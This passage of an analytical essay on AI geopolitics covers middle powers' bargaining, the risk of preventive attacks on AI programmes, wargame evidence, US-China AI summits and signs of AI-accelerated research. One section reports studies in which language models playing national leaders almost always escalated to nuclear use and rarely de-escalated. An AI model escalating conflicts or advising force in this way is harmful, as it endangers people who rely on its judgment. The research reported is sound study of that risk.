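An essay from the research group Forethought argues that the United States needs help to beat China, so middle powers should demand continued access to the best American AI in return for chips and diplomatic support. They could also host data centres and invest in American AI companies. Their main threat would be to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. For that threat to work, they would need a real relationship with China, which the United States might see as a betrayal.

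Forethought's most dramatic suggestion is to give allies "kill switches" for American data centres. If the United States accepted their chips and later cut off their access to AI, they could sabotage the data centres, as agreed in advance. This might make an American promise of access more believable, but it would leave a serious weakness in American defences, and the United States would have every reason to disable the switches once it felt strong enough. Using one during a dispute over access could easily lead to war.

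Forethought also favours AI that refuses to help dominate other countries, though it admits that the United States might have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. It says middle powers should press for these terms now, because their influence will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

Countries could bargain more effectively together. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, though *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers would find replacements within a few years. The volunteer's dilemma applies here too, since a country that stops exporting loses the sales while every threatened country benefits. Refusing to export uses no force, but a superpower might respond with force, particularly if it thought a few months' delay would make it lose the race.

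In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Adrien Abecassis, Jonathan Barry and colleagues propose that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Such a partnership would probably not overtake the United States, but even a second-rate AI industry might help the member states protect themselves and depend less on a more powerful ally.

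### Threats, sabotage and open attack

| Outsider | Main fear | Means of slowing a superpower's AI | Main restraint | Likeliest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Loss of rank, and perhaps eventually of its deterrent | Cyberattack, sabotage, a large nuclear arsenal | Fear of nuclear war, and hope that China will act | Threats and covert sabotage |
| North Korea | An attack on its leaders | Cyberattack, a few long-range missiles | Near-certain destruction in a war, dependence on China | Threats of retaliation, theft |
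| Pakistan (thin evidence) | A stronger India | Very limited | Distance, and its focus on India | More or better-hidden weapons |
| Israel (thin evidence) | Regional enemies with better AI | Cyberattack | Reliance on the United States | Alignment |
| Britain and France | Dependence on a dominant ally, or Chinese dominance | Cyberattack, nuclear arsenals | The American alliance | Bargaining, stronger nuclear forces |
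| Non-nuclear middle powers | Domination with no means of resistance | Control of key supplies, in a few cases | Retaliation, need for access to AI | Alignment, bargaining |

Russia is the only state outside the race that clearly has both a strong motive to escalate and substantial means. North Korea comes second, but its motive is mainly to protect its leaders, and its means are much weaker. Most non-nuclear middle powers may have a motive, but Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, do not.

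An open Russian attack on American AI facilities is still unlikely. It would risk nuclear war for a delay that might only help China, while Russia's large arsenal still protects it. That could change if Russian leaders came to believe that American AI would soon be able to disarm Russia and that China would neither prevent this nor share its own technology.

Russia would most likely apply pressure through threats, because it can make them with little preparation and repeat or withdraw them. However, the United States may not believe them. Covert sabotage could cause a real delay without a believable nuclear threat, and Russia could attempt it alone, so it would be a natural next step if threats failed.

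Sabotage by an outsider could also start a war between two other states. Nuclear strategists call a war started this way "catalytic." If an important American training run failed during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might suspect China first, even if Russian hackers were responsible. Russia might not intend to start a war, but it would have little control over whom the United States blamed.

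## What exercises and simulations show

Scenario analysis depends on what one writer thinks a government would do, whereas in an exercise a group of people has to choose, and some may act in ways the organisers did not expect. The few exercises on AI rivalry suggest that a trailing rival is more likely to attack than a leader, but their rules favour that result, and hardly anyone has played a state outside the rivalry.

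### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players had to respond to a Chinese attempt to build AGI. The sessions are part of a series called Day After AGI. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of these simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. RAND says each one imitates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players discuss options from their staffs before recommending what the president should do.

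In the first turn of Two Moonshots, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI. The players therefore started out representing a leading country that feared being overtaken, then had to consider that the United States might already have won. They all played American roles, so the exercise cannot show how China or an outsider would have behaved.

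Many of the proposals were peaceful. Players often wanted more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who believed that AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

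Bargaining theory would predict this. But "more aggressive" could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage or air strikes. The players also had beliefs before the exercise began. Someone who already wanted to confront China might be more inclined to think that AGI would be decisive, in which case that belief would not have caused the recommendation. To test whether it did, RAND would have to give randomly chosen groups different intelligence about how long the advantage would last and compare their decisions.

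How much time players thought they had also affected their advice, and their estimates depended partly on how they defined AGI. Officials reading the same intelligence report could therefore disagree about whether they had months to negotiate or had to act at once. Predd and colleagues found that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a breakthrough would bring a durable advantage.

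Six sessions are too few to estimate how often even these players would choose a particular action. If each group had a 30% chance of recommending sabotage, there would still be about a 12% chance that none of the six did. The exercise also begins with the crisis already under way. If half of all groups would attack in such a crisis, but the crisis had only a one in ten chance of happening, the overall chance of an attack would be 5%, even if real leaders behaved like the players. They may not, because players have to spend the session on AGI, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that many real policymakers will dismiss warnings about it. Richard Girven of RAND describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

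Another scenario in the series bears on the danger, raised in the previous section, that a victim of sabotage might blame the wrong country. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. Faster analysis would help most where an attacker had tried to make its work look like someone else's.

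### Intelligence Rising

Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, can attack a rival's programme. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard game, four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, which it may keep secret. The facilitator then resolves every team's moves at the same time, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI.

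In "quite a few games", the runner-up attacked to prevent the front-runner from getting this technology. The attacker was usually a government allied with its own country's companies, and could be American or Chinese. This suggests players responded more to their position in the race than to the country they represented. In a typical example, China and Tencent learned that Alphabet was pursuing the technology and launched a cyber operation to stop the research or steal it. Players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force. Some late-game conflicts escalated much further, and in a few games a team used nuclear weapons.

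It is unclear how common the attacks were. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write in their summary that races "often" produce military action by the loser, which sounds more frequent than "quite a few games". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind "sometimes" resort to force. No count is available. The facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. They also designed the game and decided what happened in it, as they acknowledge.

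None of the 12 recurring patterns reported from the games is an attack by the leader to preserve a monopoly. This is only weak evidence against Burdette and Demelash, who consider that the more likely kind of preventive attack. Teams often reached the most advanced technology only in the final turn, and often more than one reached it at the same time, so few players can have had a monopoly to defend for long. A fair test would start with one state already having AGI and run for several more turns.

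The final turn also makes an attack by the runner-up more likely. A team that is about to lose gains nothing by waiting and won't face retaliation, because the game is about to end, whereas a real government would have to deal with the consequences. The victory conditions also encourage an attack, since second place may count as a defeat in the game even if a real state in second place would remain rich and secure. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the frequency of late attacks as a forecast.

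### Why players attacked

The game is more useful as evidence of motives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war over AI as they watched runners-up treat the leader's success as a threat to their existence. They concluded that an agreement to respect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to avoiding an attack. This supports the argument that a trailing rival attacks mainly out of fear of domination.

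Chinese teams also became more likely to use military force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. A promise to respect Chinese sovereignty would not remove that motive, because a company that lost control of its AI could endanger China without intending to. The United States would also have to convince China that American companies were being careful. This would have been difficult in the game, since no team chose to delay deployment over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game.

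Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare and fragile. When teams reached one, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research defected. American elections also caused problems because a new president from the other party often abandoned the earlier strategy, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Teams got better results if they began cooperating early and built in strict verification, but they seldom did so.

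Theft was among the most common actions in the game. The bloc that led in AI research often trailed in cyber power, so the runner-up had both a reason to steal and the means. The games suggest that timing affects whether theft is a safer alternative to attacking, as it earlier seemed to be for China. An early theft may keep the runner-up in the race and reduce its fear, but a theft in the last turn can suddenly change who is ahead and leave the victim with no time to respond except by force. Theft sometimes led to negotiations instead, and sometimes the other teams did nothing.

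Before the last stages of a game, players mostly used military force over Taiwan. In around a third of the more recent games, China acted towards the island mainly because of computing power, and its forces invaded to seize the chip factories. The invasions set American companies back but did not stop them. Players came up with this indirect way of slowing American AI themselves, though many already knew the field and may have read about the idea beforehand.

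Western players' ideas about China probably influenced all these results. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China; eight were fully online. Many players came from Europe or the United States and were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They generally portrayed China as steadier and more careful about safety than the United States. Chinese officials might behave quite differently, so an attack by the team playing China mainly shows what informed Westerners expect Beijing to do.

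### The missing outsiders

Early, less structured versions of Intelligence Rising included other teams. Those with no advanced AI research, and no direct authority over anyone doing it, had few options and rarely changed the outcome. This agrees with the earlier finding that most outsiders lack the means to stop a superpower's programme. But it is a poor guide to Russia, whose influence would come from nuclear threats and sabotage, which don't require an AI industry. Whether such a state matters in a game depends heavily on how much the designers let it do by those means.

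Omitting outside states also affects the result for the trailing rival. In a game with only two governments, the trailing rival knows that nobody else will stop the leader. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, each state became less likely to strike as more states felt threatened. China and Russia might each attack less often in a game where either could leave the attack to the other. Root's two-player model of mutual sabotage has the same limitation.

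*AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. People from government, academia and business took part. The exercise is evidence that Canada, a middle power, takes the security risks of AI seriously, but it doesn't show that Canada would be willing to use force in response.

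### Games between AI models

Researchers can run far more games if AI models play them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had pairs of models act as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, one the aggressor and the other the defender. Both chose their moves at the same time for up to 40 turns, using options based on the strategist Herman Kahn's 44-step ladder of escalation. According to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, the players were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and one of the two states had better technology but a weaker military.

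Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games. They had eight ways to de-escalate, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but used none of these options in 21 games. After an enemy's nuclear strike, they did reduce their level of violence 25% of the time, presumably by choosing a milder attack rather than conceding anything.

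None of these crises concerned an attack on an AI programme, and even if they had, the results would provide little evidence about who attacks first. If nuclear weapons are used in nearly every game, the models playing the technologically stronger and weaker states will both look dangerous. The results also match human behaviour poorly, since no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 despite several severe crises.

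The game's rules may be partly responsible for the escalation. When both sides move at the same time, both can escalate because each expects the other to back down. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another game between AI players, over a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could be a model's training, its instructions or the design of the game, and researchers could find out by changing one of these at a time.

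Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to using such games for policy without an auditable case that they are safe. One danger Matlin identifies is that a language model that decides what happens after each move can escalate a crisis even when the players are cautious. Human facilitators can do the same. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator who expected races to end in war could make war more likely by how he resolved an ambiguous action.

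*Human vs. Machine* (2024) examined whether using language models in military decisions would increase the risk of escalation. It put human experts and model-simulated players through the same US-China crisis over Taiwan and reported differences in their behaviour. Such experiments may therefore reveal more about the advice a government could receive from its AI systems than about what its leaders would decide without them. If both governments relied on such advice during a crisis, a model's tendency to escalate could itself be dangerous, whichever state was ahead.

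## What governments have said and done

What governments say and spend is better evidence of what they fear than how players behave in an exercise, because governments have to live through the wars they start. Their words can still mislead, since a government planning an attack has reason to hide it. Japan was still negotiating with Washington when it attacked the United States in 1941. But preventive attacks often follow years of public warnings. Benjamin Netanyahu had been warning of Israel's annihilation for more than a decade when Israel bombed Iran in 2025. If a government believed that AI was about to leave it permanently at a rival's mercy, its speeches, budgets or threats would probably show some sign of that belief.

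### China's aims and complaints

In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. National programmes such as "AI Plus" promote its use in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. A government with these aims would judge its progress by how many factories and hospitals used AI. News that an American laboratory had crossed some threshold would not, by itself, convince it that permanent decline had begun.

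Chan's account has exceptions. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI, and China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that American talk of a race could persuade it to try.

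China's spending on AI is growing quickly. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes an $8 billion national AI investment fund in 2025 and a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. Spending on this scale could reflect fear, or simply an expectation that AI will make Chinese industry more productive. The chip programme looks more like an emergency effort. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project and says the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls. But the programme aims to make China independent of foreign suppliers, which is a slow and peaceful response to the American lead.

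Chinese officials complain mostly about exclusion. In July 2026, after senior American officials had called for investigations of Chinese companies over distillation, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "a typical form of AI hegemony". Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests. In a dispute over sanctions, that most naturally means trade retaliation, though the phrase could cover more. The statement contains nothing like the Israeli warnings about Iran. The same spokesperson asked for more dialogue on AI and said that some Chinese models had already reached leading levels.

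Other Chinese statements sound more confident than afraid. *Tokenpolitik* describes a speech in which President Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions and thought these would only speed up China's progress towards self-sufficiency. By Copeland's reasoning, a state that sees itself as rising should wait.

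Chinese leaders would have reasons to sound confident even if they were worried, since they want foreign partners and would not want to reveal a weakness. Their actions are harder to fake than their statements. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, and a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would probably want to keep those models in China. But a worried government might still allow the releases, because free models draw customers away from American companies and win China influence abroad.

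### American dominance without force

President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters of MAIM expect such language to frighten rivals. But Trump also insists that the United States is ahead and will stay ahead, so these statements do not suggest that it is about to attack anyone. The most explicit American discussion of bombing data centres is Stokes's report for CNAS, a think tank, and is not government policy.

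The United States does try to hold China back by other means. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It has also added the rule, described at the start, on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. That rule closes a gap that let Chinese developers use the best American chips without importing them. Washington is also trying to win other countries over to American technology. The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American hardware and software to allies and partners, and a separate initiative, Pax Silica, aims to build a secure technology supply chain with them.

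These measures are preventive in the ordinary sense, since they are meant to stop a rival from catching up. They are much less dangerous than bombing because they leave China's existing computers running and give the country time to find substitutes.

But American policy has not been consistent. The Trump administration also allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises an argument by Janet Egan and James Sanders that such sales threaten one of the main advantages American AI has over China's. A government that thought its survival depended on those chips would be unlikely to let them be sold for a share of the revenue. The sales therefore suggest that Washington sees AI partly as a business, even though the president writes about winning.

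### Do export controls make an attack more likely?

Export controls reduce the United States' motive to attack. A country that leads in AI and can slow its rival through licensing has less need to consider bombing and less reason to fear being overtaken. For China, the effect depends on how long the controls will work.

Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Individual Chinese chips will probably remain well behind Nvidia's best. The main obstacle is the lack of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.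 A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of one, but commercial use is probably years away.

If Chinese leaders believe these plans will succeed, they can treat their weakness as temporary. In the earlier bargaining example, a trailing rival would wait out a short weakness but not a long one. Beijing's choice therefore depends on whether its leaders expect Chinese factories to catch up before AI becomes decisive. A leader who expects AI to improve gradually over 20 years would probably invest and wait, but one who expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 could agree with all of Chan's figures and still conclude that the new factories will come too late.

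Limits on chip sales restrict what China can buy today, while limits on chipmaking equipment restrict what it can make for years to come. Egan and Michelle Nie, also writing for CNAS, favour both because they would extend the lead of the United States and its allies. According to bargaining theory, equipment controls are more dangerous because they hinder the recovery that gives China a reason to be patient. The rule on remote access has a similar but smaller effect, because it makes the fast-follower strategy harder.

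However, controls that keep China several years behind might also convince it that attacking would be pointless, because the United States could rebuild its data centres before China caught up. If controls were lifted, China might overtake the United States, which would then have the motive to attack. Any level of control leaves at least one of the two governments afraid of the other, but a modest and predictable restriction should alarm Beijing less than one that seems designed to be permanent.

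China has so far responded to export controls with investment, smuggling, distillation and protests. Four years of controls without an attack are some evidence that controls alone do not provoke one. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Chinese models stayed within months of American ones during those years, so the controls never produced the lasting gap that would be dangerous according to the theory.

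### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have negotiated throughout this rivalry. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

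*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title is not evidence that the governments are negotiating over machines far more capable than humans.

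They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating. A communication channel would be useful if an American training run failed during a crisis and officials suspected Chinese sabotage. China could deny responsibility within hours, but a guilty government would issue the same denial, so the channel would help most if both sides were willing to share technical evidence about the failure.

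Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but does not specify them.

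The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had reached a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

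If both countries keep to it, this agreement could make an accidental or automated attack less likely, especially in a crisis when each side fears a first strike. But keeping humans in charge would not stop a preventive attack, which human leaders would decide on after weighing the alternatives.

The summits left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has announced any limit on its own AI development or promised to leave the other's data centres alone. The new arrangements may reduce misunderstanding, but they do little to solve the commitment problem. Regular meetings are still useful, because a Chinese government that hopes to negotiate looser controls next year has a reason not to attack this year.

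### Russia and the middle powers

Russia's public position is harder to read. Putin's old remark that the winner in AI would rule the world suggests that he might see an American victory as a disaster. In November 2023 he told a conference in Moscow that foreign domination of AI in Russia would be unacceptable and dangerous. He was objecting to dependence on Western systems, and he promised more support for Russian research so that Russia could build its own. He did not threaten the countries that are ahead in either remark. But Russia often relies on ambiguous threats, so the absence of an explicit one is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be for most governments.

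Middle powers mainly ask for access to AI and some influence over the rules. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted American security conditions so that they can buy large quantities of chips. This fits the earlier prediction that middle powers would align or bargain.

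China and the United States are making it harder for other countries to stay friendly with both. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Reports emerged in August that Washington planned to tell members of its own AI partnership that they could not belong to "duplicative initiatives". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). If countries have to pick a side, those that pick the loser may have no access to the best AI and little influence over the winner. This would give them more to fear without giving them the means to attack.

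### Iran's strikes on data centres

In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its retaliation for the American and Israeli attack that had begun on 28 February. Iran is not a leading AI developer, but it damaged the property of one of the largest American AI companies.

The strikes show that an outside state can hit commercial data centres within range of its weapons, and that in a war it may be willing to do so even though civilians depend on them. Iran's attacks were much easier because the Emirates and Bahrain lie just across the Gulf. It could not have bombed a site in Virginia or Texas in the same way. The danger to American AI from such attacks will therefore grow if American companies put more of their computing power in the region, as they would under the agreement between the United States and the Emirates on a large AI cluster.

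The strikes provide very little evidence that states will use force to prevent a rival from developing advanced AI. Iran was already fighting a much stronger enemy, so it was not acting to head off a future threat. It also attacked American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which suggests that it was trying to make the war more damaging for the United States and its partners however it could. It would have had that motive regardless of AGI. Damage to regional cloud services also could not have done much to delay the American companies' most advanced models.

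The strikes are also weak evidence of how Washington would respond to an attack in peacetime. The United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran risked less by adding data centres to its targets than China or Russia would by starting a conflict with an attack on one. The strikes may still set a lasting precedent. Delaney argued that physical attacks on civilian AI projects were far outside current norms, and that argument is now somewhat weaker, at least for countries already at war.

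### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Governments could become more fearful if they saw evidence that the American lead in AI had become self-reinforcing. Some evidence of this kind appeared in November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic had given access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

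Published figures on China's lag in AI could reassure Beijing for some time after it had reason to be alarmed. If China starts six months behind and the American pace doubles while the Chinese pace stays the same, the gap in capability will triple in a year, from six months' worth of progress at the old pace to 18. But the most common measure of the gap, the time since American models were at the level of today's Chinese ones, will rise only from six months to nine. If Chinese developers instead achieve the same speed-up six months after the Americans, that measure will not change, although the gap in capability will double.

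METR's finding covers one company and one kind of task, so a doubling at Anthropic doesn't mean the whole American industry has doubled its pace. That doubling is also far from the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja propose as a red line. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

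Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that in October the company reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Later, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant something looser than the measured acceleration the company had denied. A Chinese intelligence analyst could believe the October report and dismiss Kavukcuoglu's claim as marketing, or conclude that the company was hiding its progress and he had accidentally revealed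 it.

This is the ambiguity Kreps warned about, and secrecy makes it worse. In the public version of the assessment, Anthropic omitted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers accelerate too. That left Beijing with an alarming conclusion and little way to check it. If Anthropic had published everything, Chinese leaders might have found that they had less to fear, or Chinese companies might have learned how to achieve the same speed-up. Either result would have weakened China's motive to attack, but the second would also have narrowed the United States' lead.
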